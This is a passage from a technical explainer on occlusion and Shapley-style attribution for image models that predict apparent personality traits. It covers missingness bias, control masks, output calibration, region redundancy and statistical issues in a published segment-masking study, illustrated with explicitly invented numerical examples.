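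### Measuring the bias with control masks

A classifier with missingness bias predicts some classes too often on masked images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p′(c) ln [p′(c) / p(c)].

Here p(c) is the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class c, p′(c) is the share of masked images, and the sum runs over all classes. D is 0 if the shares are equal. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans healthy and half diseased, but labels 80% of them healthy after random masking. Then D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. D doesn't detect errors that cancel out. If masking changed the labels of ten scans from healthy to diseased and of ten others from diseased to healthy, D would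 still be 0.

Trait models have no crossword class for their predictions to drift towards. A disturbed extraversion model still returns an ordinary-looking number, slightly higher or lower than before, which the analyst could mistake for the contribution of the hidden region. A natural substitute for D is the average shift under masks that cover no region in particular:

B(A) = average of [f(x) − f(x with M hidden)],

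taken over many images x and many random masks M of area A. Subtracting B(A) from the score of a region with the same area gives a corrected score, a(R) − B(A).

To continue with invented numbers, suppose that hiding the hair lowers predicted extraversion by 0.020, and that random grey masks of equal area lower it by 0.015 on average. Only 0.005 of the drop is then specific to hair. The other three-quarters is the average effect of covering that much of the image with grey.

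How much the 0.005 difference means depends on how much the scores vary across random masks. If those scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.010, about 31% of random masks lower the score at least as much as the hair mask does, so the result for a single frame could easily be chance. If the difference between hair and control varies by the same amount across 2,000 frames, the standard error of its mean would be about 0.0002, and the difference would be clear.

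The correction isn't exact, because a random mask also hides useful information, such as half of a smile. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses random masking as a reference and attributes the fall in a classifier's output to both lost information and unnatural input. The 0.015 is therefore partly due to lost information, and subtracting all of it may understate the role of hair. Strictly, the corrected score measures how much more the hair matters than an average area of the same size. Placing the control masks only on blank wall would remove less information, but a patch on a wall may also disturb the network less than a patch next to the face.

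Controls should match the region in shape as well as area. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 0.24 when grey squares covered the image in random order and 0.37 when they covered the most relevant squares first. Covering the most relevant squares first did less damage because those squares form one patch, while scattered squares resemble a maze. A control made of scattered squares would therefore exaggerate the bias of a hair mask, which is usually a single piece.

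Balasubramanian and Feizi also designed a control for the outline. They divide the change in a masked image into the lost content, the new colour and the shape of the mask. To isolate the shape, they cut an object's mask into quarters and move each to the opposite corner of the image, which keeps the area and colour but destroys the outline. If a network recognises the object much better with the original mask than with the broken one, the outline is probably helping. The network recognised sunglasses comparatively well with a black or grey mask in the original position, presumably because a black patch of that shape looks much like sunglasses.

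An analyst could shift the hair mask sideways onto the wall, keeping its area and outline. This would work in the wide frames of the First Impressions clips, but Kosinski's faces are cropped too tightly.

### Correcting the output afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues propose to leave the fill alone and correct the model's output. Their method, MCal, adds one small layer after the finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. If z is the list of raw scores that the model gives to its classes, the added layer computes

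R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. To fit them, they run the model on pairs of images, one intact and one masked, and adjust W and b until the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the original prediction for the intact one as closely as possible. With m classes there are only m² + m numbers to fit, or 20 for a model that sorts brain scans into four classes. Fitting takes seconds, and the problem is convex, meaning that a standard procedure won't get stuck in a solution that merely looks best locally.

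The bias grows with the amount of masking, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each masking rate, from none to fifteen-sixteenths of the image. They tested MCal on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, as well as on medical text and tables. In one example, a model found a brain tumour in the intact scan but called the patient healthy when parts of the scan outside the tumour were masked. MCal consistently reduced the KL measure and often beat retraining and changes to the network's design, though retraining did better on the brain scans. A single correction for all masking rates usually did worse than retraining. With MCal, LIME and a second attribution method also picked out regions of the brain scans that, shown alone, better preserved the model's prediction.

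*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) reports the related problem that classifiers give unreliable probabilities for the altered images that explanations depend on. MCal focuses on the drift towards particular classes.

Sridhar and colleagues test neither faces nor models that return a continuous score. For a trait model with one output, the correction would need only two numbers, w and b, to map each score s to ws + b. An analyst could fit them by minimising the squared difference between the corrected and intact scores, which would remove the average shift. But if w is positive, the correction preserves the order of the masked outputs, so it could not change which of two equally large regions in an image has the higher signed score. It could reorder only regions of different sizes, which get different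 corrections. For a model with five traits, the correction would have 30 numbers to fit and more freedom. For example, it could adjust extraversion according to predicted agreeableness.

Sridhar and colleagues fitted their correction using masks of randomly chosen squares, so it may not suit a single large patch in the shape of a face. The fitting target is always the intact prediction, so the correction also compensates for information that the mask removed. Hiding the face should make a prediction worse, and a correction that undid all of this would hide the prediction's dependence on the face, which occlusion is meant to measure.

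### Features that count by their absence

Even a perfect fill would miss some of what a model uses. Suppose a model gives men without beards a higher conscientiousness score because one unit adds 0.05 by default and switches off when another unit detects a beard. With a grey patch over a clean-shaven man's chin, the model still detects no beard, so the prediction doesn't change and the chin's occlusion score is 0. The same patch on a bearded man hides his beard, so the unit switches on and the prediction rises by 0.05, which gives his chin an occlusion score of −0.05. The model applies the same rule to both men, but occlusion reveals it only in the bearded man's photograph.

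Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A unit encodes the absence of a feature if adding the feature lowers the unit's activity. To find such units in networks trained on ImageNet, they took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either a random piece of another image or a piece that the unit responded to least. In VGG19, average activity was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating patch. The random patches serve the same purpose as control masks. They show that most of the drop came from the patch's content rather than the presence of a foreign square. Many of the units seemed to help separate similar classes, for example by responding to features of one dog breed and switching off at features of another.

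A model can also rely on the absence of a feature after researchers have tried to stop it using the feature itself. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. The standard remedy of penalising the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign raised accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But the network classified only 17% of malignant lesions with patches correctly, apparently because it still used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising it for using either the patch or its absence raised that figure to 43%. It also raised accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

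Glasses raise a similar difficulty, because a person without them has no glasses region to hide. Sarridis and colleagues' method averages over the photographs in which glasses appear, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of glasses for the majority, who don't wear them. Signed scores from people who wear glasses give indirect evidence. If hiding the glasses raises a predicted score, their absence may also raise the scores of people without them. The more direct test is to add glasses to a face without them, which requires a realistic edit instead of a fill.

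Some fills happen to resemble the feature they replace. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe pressure recordings of the oesophagus in which dark areas can indicate missing muscle contractions. They study a method that multiplies each pixel's attribution by its difference from a reference image. With a black reference, this difference disappears in the areas that reveal the disease. Occlusion has the same weakness, because replacing black pixels with black changes nothing. A grey fill changes grey hair less than it changes black or blond hair, which could make hair look less important for older people.

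Geiger and colleagues solve this by comparing a diseased recording with a generated healthy version of the same recording. Traits have no obvious equivalent. A healthy oesophagus is a natural reference for a diseased one, but the reference for a particular hairstyle could be a bald head, an average haircut or the same hair tied back, and each would give the hair a different score.

### When several fills agree

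An analyst might repeat the test with several fills and trust any ranking of regions that stays the same. This is reasonable because grey, noise and blur have different flaws, so a ranking they share is unlikely to come from the colour of one fill. Explanations can fail this test, as LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 did with eight colours.

However, agreement between fills is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the fills also share flaws. They all cover the same area and follow the same outline. In the invented example below, hair covers a large part of the image and the eyes a small part. The control columns show the effect of random masks of the same size.

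| Fill | Hair | Hair control | Hair, corrected | Eyes | Eyes control | Eyes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Blur | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

With all three fills, hair ranks above the eyes before correction and below them after it. The uncorrected ranking is the same across fills only because hair is the larger region, so agreement across fills supports a ranking only if each fill has its own controls.

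Blücher and colleagues measured how confident a classifier remains in its original answer as random regions disappear. The choice of fill affected this confidence most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. They then used 40 combinations of fill, region size and network to rank attribution methods by how well they identify important regions. The combinations produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions disappeared first and 23 when the least important did. These rankings compare methods rather than regions of a face, but they show how easily an analyst could pick a fill that gives a convenient answer.

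With segments that follow the objects in the image, as in face parsing, the results varied much less between fills. However, Blücher and colleagues link the higher confidence under simple fills to information that leaks through the outline. If grey, black and noise all leave the same silhouette of long hair, they may agree because none of them hid its length. Generated content is a stricter test because it can replace the silhouette, although Blücher and colleagues found that it fits less convincingly into irregular segments than into squares. If grey and generated hair still give the same ranking after subtracting controls for each, the patch's colour and sharp outline are unlikely to explain it.

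## When regions carry the same information

Hiding one region at a time can be misleading, even with a perfect fill, because another region may carry the same information. A person's face and hair, for instance, both indicate gender. A model trained on the First Impressions labels may give women higher openness scores, as the raters tended to do. If an analyst covers a woman's hair, the model can still detect her gender from her face, so her predicted openness hardly falls. The same happens if the analyst covers only her face, because her hair is still visible. Both regions therefore get importance scores near zero, although covering them together would lower the prediction considerably.

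*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which two inputs play the same critical role in a prediction but the model needs only one of them. Removing them one at a time gives each a score of zero.

Regions that matter only in combination cause the opposite error. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to predicted conscientiousness only when it detects both a suit and an office. Hiding either one removes the full 0.10, so the two measured effects sum to 0.20, twice the effect of hiding both. An analyst who starts from a blank image and reveals only one of the regions finds no effect.

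The fill can also create such combinations. In an example from *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), replacing either of two pixels in a small photograph of a skunk changes a classifier's output to "mouse", but replacing both leaves it as "skunk", probably because a single black pixel in the fur resembles an eye. Testing each pixel separately would wrongly suggest that the classifier needs both to recognise the skunk.

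### Three choices behind a region score

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that three choices define 26 existing explanation methods, including occlusion and LIME: how to remove features, which output to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. These choices can be combined in any way. In its original form, occlusion replaces one part of the image at a time with a constant value and measures how the prediction changes.

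How a region is removed affects how much credit regions share. Suppose a model of apparent openness uses only hair and gives 0.60 for long hair and 0.50 for short hair. If the hair is covered with grey, revealing a woman's face doesn't change the score. But an inpainter given only her face might draw long hair 80% of the time, for an average score of 0.58. Given neither region, it might do so half the time, for an average of 0.55. The face then gets 0.03 of credit, even though the model doesn't use faces.

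*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that correlated features share credit when masked features are filled in based on the visible ones, because the fill brings in information about all of them. Covert and colleagues consider this useful for finding hidden influences, such as bias from a sensitive attribute, but suggest other fills for users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

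The sign of a region's score can depend on which output the analysis measures. Suppose the raters gave a speaker 0.60, and the model predicts 0.65 for the full frame and 0.63 with the background hidden. The background raises the prediction by 0.02, but it also raises the error from 0.03 to 0.05. Its score is therefore positive if the analysis measures the prediction and negative if it measures accuracy.

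Regions that contribute independently can look redundant when a model converts log-odds into a probability, as Kosinski's does. Suppose that two regions each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either region and to 0.98 with both. Each region therefore adds 0.38 on its own, but hiding it in the full image removes only 0.10. The regions appear to overlap only because a probability can't exceed 1. In log-odds, each region contributes 2 in both tests.

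### One frame, three scores

To compare ways of summarising influence, let v(S) be the model's score when only the regions in the set S are visible. N is the set of all regions and ∅ is the empty set. In this notation, the ordinary occlusion score of region i, or remove-one score, is:

r(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

The keep-one score is the region's effect on an otherwise hidden image:

k(i) = v({i}) − v(∅).

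The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For an image, it averages a region's contribution over every order in which an analyst could reveal the regions:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of regions, |S| is the number of regions in S, and the sum is over every set S that does not contain i. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

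In an invented example, a model of apparent openness gives these scores to eight versions of one frame:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Face | 0.62 |
| Hair | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.52 |
| Face and hair | 0.63 |
| Face and background | 0.64 |
| Hair and background | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.65 |

Hiding the face from the full frame lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.62, so its remove-one score is 0.03. Revealing the face in the blank frame raises the score from 0.50 to 0.62, so its keep-one score is 0.12. For the Shapley value, the weights are 1/3 when no other region is visible, 1/6 for each case with one other region visible, and 1/3 when both others are visible:

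φ(face) = 1/3 × 0.12 + 1/6 × 0.03 + 1/6 × 0.12 + 1/3 × 0.03 = 0.075.

The two middle terms are the face's contributions when the hair (0.63 − 0.60) or the background (0.64 − 0.52) is already visible. The same calculations for the other regions give:

| | Face | Hair | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove-one | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Keep-one | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Shapley value | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.020 | 0.15 |

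Remove-one ranks the background above the hair, although the hair on its own raises the score five times as much. The background adds 0.02, whatever else is visible. The hair adds 0.10 if the face is hidden but only 0.01 if the face is visible.

The interaction between the face and the hair measures this overlap:

v(face and hair) − v(face) − v(hair) + v(∅) = 0.63 − 0.62 − 0.60 + 0.50 = −0.09.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) uses a related measure, based on Shapley values, that turns negative when two patches carry nearly the same information. The interaction between the suit and the office is +0.10.

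The full frame scores 0.15 higher than the blank one, and either the face or the hair alone can provide 0.09 of this. The remove-one scores leave out the shared 0.09, so they sum to 0.06. The keep-one scores count it for both regions and sum to 0.24. The Shapley values give half of it to each region, so they sum to 0.15. In this frame, each Shapley value is halfway between the region's other two scores, but that doesn't hold in general when three or more regions interact.

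### What averaging can hide

Only Shapley values meet all four of these conditions. The values sum to the difference between the model's scores for the full and the blank image. Two regions that contribute equally in every combination get equal values, and a region that never changes the score gets zero. If an analyst adds two outputs together, such as extraversion and openness, each region's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two traits. Covert and colleagues argue that these properties make Shapley values the most complete summary, but add that how much other methods' shortcomings matter depends on the use.

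Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, take the opposite view for statistical models, measuring a variable's importance by how much it improves prediction. Removing a variable that duplicates another doesn't reduce accuracy, so they consider a score of zero correct, though easy to misread as meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on the variable. They also show that correlation distorts Shapley values. When d variables are exact copies, the one that determines the outcome gets only 1/d of the credit, while a variable with no direct effect can get a large value because it copies one that has an effect. They recommend a slightly modified version of leaving out one variable at a time.

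When regions carry the same information, the Shapley value of one region depends on how the analyst divides the others. Suppose the face and the hair each fully reveal gender, and revealing it raises the score by 0.12. Each region then gets a Shapley value of 0.06. If the analyst splits the face into an upper and a lower half, and each half also fully reveals gender, all three regions get 0.04, so the hair's value falls by a third even though the model has not changed.

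Averaging a region's effect can also hide a change in its sign. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, trained a network to distinguish dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog image, 30% of the cat images and no bird images. The marker raised the "cat" score when little of a cat was visible, presumably because it ruled out a bird, but lowered the score when most of the cat was visible, probably because it made a dog more likely. The Shapley value averages a region's effect over every possible number of visible regions, weighting each number equally, so it can be positive even for a region that lowers the score of the full image.

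Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. In one, a fire lowered the score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80 when much of the surrounding image was visible, yet its Shapley value was 3.60. They suggest supplementing Shapley values with the least core, another way to divide the total. A group of regions falls short when its values add up to less than the group achieves alone, and the least core makes the largest such shortfall as small as possible. With this method, the fire's value fell to 0.85. For the invented openness frame, the least core gives the same values as the Shapley method, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity about how to credit redundant regions. A remove-one score would be the simplest check on whether a region raises or lowers the actual prediction.

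Zheng and Raskutti (2026) emphasise in *MinShap* that whether a region contributes is a separate question from whether it is redundant. In one of their examples, a second variable is a noisy copy of the first, a third is a noisy copy of the second, and the outcome is a noisy copy of the third. Once the third is known, the first two add no information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are still 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for the third.

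To detect redundancy, Zheng and Raskutti use a variable's smallest contribution across all combinations instead of its average. This works if a variable that adds nothing in one combination also adds nothing when more variables are known. The suit and the office violate that condition because each adds nothing alone, so its minimum is zero, but hiding either from the full image causes a drop of 0.10.

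### Sixty-four versions of each image

Exact Shapley values require the score for every combination of regions, which means 2ⁿ model runs per frame for n regions. With six segments, each frame needs 64 runs, so 2,000 frames need 128,000. At the earlier estimate of 7 milliseconds per run, that takes about 15 minutes, compared with under two minutes for remove-one scores. With 19 segments, a single frame needs 524,288 runs, or about an hour, so analysts usually sample random orders of the regions instead. Nagarajan and colleagues divided each image in the marker experiment into 64 squares and used 100 random orders per image.

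The larger difficulty with Shapley values is that most of the 64 versions they require hide much of the image, which makes missingness bias worse. Of these versions, 42 hide at least three of the six segments, and half hide the background, which may fill much of the frame. Remove-one scores use only the original and the six versions with one segment hidden.

The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose that, in the three-region example, grey lowers the openness score by an extra 0.06 whenever it covers two or more regions. The remove-one scores don't change, because they never involve more than one hidden region. The keep-one scores don't change either, because the shift affects both images in each comparison. But every Shapley value rises by 0.02, which doubles the background's from 0.020 to 0.040. Keep-one scores, however, depend entirely on the model's response to nearly blank images,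 and a shift that varied with the hidden area would distort them too.

A vision transformer needs no fill, because an analyst can drop the hidden squares or block the network's access to them, as in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024). Other networks need separate control masks for each heavily masked version of the image, which at least doubles the number of runs.

In *PCEvE*, Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2024) computed exact Shapley values for named parts of children's drawings of people. One of their networks predicted whether the drawn figure was male or female. They made 128 versions of each drawing by hiding every combination of seven parts, including hair, eyes and feet, behind patches in the drawing's average colour. Hair most often ranked first for female figures and feet for male ones. The drawings were mostly white, so the patches probably looked like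 blank paper, and the rest of the figure stayed visible. Covering the face or background of a photograph is likely to disturb a network much more.

As a check, Lee and colleagues measured the network's accuracy with only one part and the torso visible, and again with only that part hidden. They made six comparisons, using two sets of drawings and a set of car photographs. In all six, accuracy was highest when the visible part was the one that most often ranked first. In five, accuracy was lowest when that part was hidden. This supports the choice of the top part, but the order of the other parts could still depend on which score is used. In the invented frame, all three methods rank the face first but disagree about hair and background.

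### Choosing a score

A job applicant who wants to know whether hiding the room would change their predicted openness needs the remove-one score, ideally computed with the fill they would use, such as a blurred background. An auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to hair when the face is covered needs a keep-one score. The Shapley value is the natural choice for a report that divides the difference in predicted scores between the full and blank frames among the regions.

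None of these scores can replace the others. If the applicant relied on the hair's Shapley value of 0.055, they would expect covering their hair to lower the predicted score by much more than the actual 0.01. The auditor could wrongly conclude from the remove-one score of 0.01 that the model barely responds to hair, when hair alone raises the predicted score by 0.10.

Some researchers combine several kinds of removal. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024), which studies software that decides whether two photographs show the same person, removes parts of the face one at a time and then cumulatively, and averages the two results. This captures some interactions, but the cumulative scores depend on the order of removal. If each step removes the region with the largest effect, the order in the invented frame is face (0.03), hair (0.10) and background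 (0.02). Averaging these with the remove-one scores ranks the hair (0.055) above the face (0.03), even though the face has a larger effect both alone and in the full frame.

Hiding pairs of regions finds overlaps more directly, without masking most of the image. Six segments form 15 pairs, so an analyst needs 22 runs per frame, including the original and the six single removals. In the invented frame, hiding the face and hair together lowers the score by 0.13, while the drops from hiding each separately add up to only 0.04. The difference of 0.09 is the same overlap as before, and the background stays visible throughout.

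## A segment-level test of an apparent-personality network

Güçlütürk and colleagues tested which parts of a video affect the personality scores predicted by the network in the opening example, and whether different parts matter for different traits. They hid areas with sliding grey squares in one experiment and hid six segments in another. Both experiments hid only one area at a time, so regions that carry the same information may look less important than they are.

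The network normally processes every frame of a clip and averages the resulting features. In these experiments it received only the first frame, together with the whole soundtrack. It was also trained on single frames. Güçlütürk and colleagues explain in *Deep Impression* that each training input was one random frame, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, with about three seconds of sound. The crop covers 43% of the frame, so it often left out part of the speaker or the room. But cropping doesn't put a grey patch where the missing region was, and nothing in the training procedure prepared the network for such patches.

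The first frame may also not represent the rest of the clip. Someone who smiles for most of the 15 seconds may have a neutral expression at the start, so covering the mouth in that frame would not hide a smile.

### Squares, then segments

The sliding-square experiment produced a map for each frame of the combined change in all five scores at each position of the square. The largest changes were on the face. In some videos, background objects also changed the scores, but by less. These findings come from inspecting the maps by eye, and Güçlütürk and colleagues give no average for faces or backgrounds, so the size of the difference is unknown. A 10-pixel square also hides a larger share of a nose than of a bookcase, which could make the background look less important than it is.

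A face parser divided the first frame of every test clip into background, hair, eyes, nose, mouth and skin (the rest of the face plus the ears and neck). The researchers covered each region with grey, subtracted the new score from the original one and used a t-test to check whether the average difference across videos differed significantly from zero.

Six regions and five traits make 30 tests. At the usual significance level of 0.05, one or two would probably be significant by chance even if no region mattered. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If they counted all 30, a result needed a p-value below 0.0017 to be significant.

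Seventeen of the 30 combinations were significant. In the table, "rises" and "falls" describe how the score changed when grey covered the region. "Negative" and "positive" are short for the researchers' terms "negatively modulated" and "positively modulated", which are harder to interpret. A dash means no significant change.

| Region | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
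|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | Falls | Rises | – | – |
| Skin | Falls | Falls | – | – | – |
| Mouth | – | – | – | Rises | Rises |
| Eyes | Negative | – | – | Positive | Positive |
| Hair | Negative | – | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Nose | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | – |

Every region affected at least two traits, and the hair and the nose each affected four of the five. Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since the nose covers far less of the frame than the background but affected twice as many traits.

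The researchers conclude that different regions influence different traits. The background results support this, because covering the background raised extraversion scores and lowered conscientiousness scores. Differences in statistical significance are weaker evidence. Hair had a significant effect on extraversion but not on conscientiousness, yet the two effects could be almost equal if they fell just on either side of the significance threshold. To show that hair matters more for extraversion, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects.

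### Which way the scores moved

The direction of the effect is clear for only six of the 17 results, those for background, skin and mouth. The other 11 are worded ambiguously. For example, "hair negatively modulated agreeableness" could mean that hair lowers the score, so covering it raises the score, or that covering the hair lowers the score.

Güçlütürk and colleagues' definitions suggest that the hair itself lowers the score. They use "modulating" for the influence of a region, not of covering it. They also subtract the masked prediction from the original, so a region gets a negative value when covering it raises the score. In a parallel experiment on sound, they explain that a positive value means masking lowered the score.

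The results give some support to the opposite meaning. Covering the skin lowered agreeableness. If "negative" means that covering a region lowers the score, then covering the hair, nose or eyes lowered agreeableness too. Otherwise, covering any of those three raised it, which is possible but more complicated to explain.

The caption of the segment maps doesn't make clear whether the colours show the direction of an effect or only its size. In the caption, cold colours mark less relevant regions, and crosses mark changes "not significantly above zero". On a signed scale, a strongly negative region would have the coldest colour despite being highly relevant, so the colours may show only size. Taken literally, "above zero" would also rule out significant negative changes, but the text reports effects in both directions. The caption for the sound experiment uses the same phrase for results that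 can be significant on either side of zero, so the phrase probably means "different from zero".

The neuroticism results are also ambiguous, because a high score on that trait in the dataset means "comfortable" and Güçlütürk and colleagues don't say whether they reversed the scale. If they didn't, covering the mouth made the network rate speakers as more comfortable, not more neurotic.

### The sound experiment

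For the sound experiment, Güçlütürk and colleagues kept the frame fixed and removed one 30-hertz band of frequencies at a time, using 100 filters spaced evenly between 50 and 3,000 hertz. Many bands affected agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Fewer affected extraversion and openness, and those were all at low frequencies, which correspond mostly to vowels.

The experiment is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the network may rely more on the image than on the sound for extraversion and openness. Removing a band 30 hertz wide leaves nearly all of the speech intact, and neighbouring frequencies carry much the same information, so the network could depend heavily on the voice without responding much to any single filter. A more direct test would compare the effect of silencing the whole soundtrack with that of covering the whole frame, although both inputs would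 be very unusual for the network.

### Clothing, hands and neck

Because the "background" also included clothes, hands and arms, the experiment can't separate the effect of clothing from that of the room. The fall in predicted conscientiousness could come from covering a smart jacket or a tidy shelf, and the grey itself may account for part of it.

Güçlütürk and colleagues also place the neck in two regions, defining skin to include it but listing it among the body parts that the background often included. The parser's training data may explain this. Güçlü and colleagues used two collections of labelled faces, Part Labels, which counts the ears and neck as skin, and Helen, which excludes both. A parser trained on Part Labels would fit the definition of skin, and one trained on Helen would fit the description of the background.

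The overlap matters most for conscientiousness, since its predicted score fell when the researchers covered either the skin or the background. If both masks sometimes included the neck, the same open collar could have contributed to both results.

### What a t-value measures

A t-value compares an average with its uncertainty. For one region and one trait, the test takes the change in score for each of n clips, calculates their mean m and standard deviation s, and computes

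t = m / (s / √n).

The standard error, s / √n, is roughly how much the mean would vary from one sample of n clips to another. With a t-value of 4, the sample mean is four standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance if the true mean were zero.

Suppose that covering the hair lowers predicted extraversion by 0.003 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over 2,000 clips. The standard error is 0.03 / √2000 = 0.00067, so t is about 4.5, well above the Bonferroni threshold of about 3.14 for 30 two-sided tests. But the average shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation. If the changes follow a normal distribution, covering the hair lowers the score in 54% of clips and raises it in the other 46%, so knowing that the effect is significant barely helps predict how a particular speaker's score will change.

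A shift of 0.003 is also small compared with the differences between people. Güçlütürk and colleagues demonstrated the network at a conference, where more than 100 people recorded short videos of themselves. The participants' predicted extraversion ranged from 0.26 to 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.059, about 20 times the shift. Ratings of a single speaker also vary by more than the shift. Escalante and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 0.068 in extraversion ratings for clips from the same video.

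The invented cases below show how t depends on the number of clips and the spread of the changes.

| Region | Clips | Mean change | Standard deviation | t | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 200 | 0.0030 | 0.030 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Hair | 2,000 | 0.0030 | 0.030 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| Hair | 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.030 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Nose | 2,000 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| Background | 2,000 | 0.0060 | 0.090 | 3.0 | 0.07 |

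With 2,000 clips, hair and nose have the same t-value, although hair shifts the average score five times as much. The background shifts it the most but misses the threshold because its effect varies so much between clips.

Güçlütürk and colleagues call their t-values "effect size" in the caption and describe them as indicating how much a region influences a trait on average. This is partly defensible because, if every test uses the same number of clips, t ranks the regions in the same order as the mean divided by the standard deviation, a common measure of effect size. With 2,000 clips, dividing t by about 45 gives that measure, so a result could pass the threshold with a mean of only 0.07 standard deviations. But t doesn't show how far the score moves, which is what most readers would take "how much" to mean.

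Brain researchers have a similar problem with maps of t-values. The guidance for AFNI, a brain-imaging software package, recommends colouring a map by the estimated effect, using the statistic only to decide which areas to highlight, and stating whether the tests were one-sided or two-sided. Güçlütürk and colleagues don't say which they used. With one-sided tests, the threshold would be about 2.9 instead of 3.14.

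### Effects that cancel out

A region can affect the score of every clip and still have a t-value of zero if the effects cancel out. Suppose covering the hair lowers predicted extraversion by 0.04 for 1,000 speakers and raises it by 0.04 for another 1,000, perhaps because the network responds differently to long and short hair. The mean change is zero, so the hair would get a cross on the map.

The 13 non-significant combinations are therefore ambiguous. Hair may have little effect on conscientiousness, or it may have strong effects that differ in direction from speaker to speaker. The sliding-square experiment doesn't have this problem, because it measures the change as a distance, which can't be negative. A part of the face could appear bright on most individual maps and still have no significant average effect in the segment experiment.

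*RHALE* (2023) presents a method for plotting a feature's average effect on a model's output. In one of its examples, the average is zero because the feature has opposite effects in two groups. To reveal such cases, the method reports the standard deviation of the individual effects alongside the average. In the hair example, a standard deviation of 0.04 alongside a mean of zero would show readers that the individual effects are not all zero.

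*AtP* (2024) describes a method for finding which internal components of a language model influence its output. It averages the absolute sizes of the effects, because positive and negative effects often cancel. It also defines a cancellation ratio,

1 − |Σ aᵢ| / Σ |aᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the effect in case i. The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same direction and 1 if they cancel completely, as in the hair example. In the earlier case, with a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the average absolute change is about 0.024, so the ratio is 0.88. The typical change in a speaker's score is eight times as large as the average shift suggests.

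Absolute changes can't be negative, so random disturbances from the grey patch push their average above zero even for an irrelevant region. Testing them against zero would make almost every region appear significant. An analyst should instead compare them with the absolute changes from control patches of the same size and shape. If those patches changed the score by 0.022 on average, an average of 0.024 for hair would be unremarkable.

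### Clips from the same video

The t-test also assumes that the clips are independent, which isn't true of First Impressions. Of the 3,060 original videos, 2,339 supplied more than one clip, and some supplied six. Two clips from one video usually show the same person with the same hair in the same room, so covering the hair probably has a similar effect in both. Treating them as independent makes the average effect look more certain than it is.

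Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, discusses it and gives a standard formula from survey research for its size, the design effect:

D = 1 + ρ(k − 1).

Here k is the average number of clips per video, and ρ is the correlation between the changes in clips from the same video. The true standard error is √D times the ordinary one, so t shrinks by the same factor.

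Across the whole dataset, the average number of clips per video, k, is 3.27. If the within-video correlation ρ is 0.5, the design effect D is 2.14, and the t-value of 4.47 in the hair example falls to 3.06, just below the Bonferroni threshold. But this probably exaggerates the problem for the test set, which contains only a fifth of the clips. Under a random split, each test clip would share its video with about 0.65 other test clips on average. Many clips from the same video did end up in different sets, which creates a separate problem because 84% of the test clips have at least one counterpart in the training set.

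| Correlation within a video | t with 0.65 other clips | t with 2.27 other clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 3.89 | 3.06 |
| 1 | 3.48 | 2.47 |

With the more realistic figure of 0.65, the hair result stays significant even if clips from the same video are perfectly correlated. Dependence between clips would mainly cast doubt on results close to the significance threshold. Güçlütürk and colleagues show their t-values as colours on an average face, so it is hard to tell how many of the 17 results are that close.

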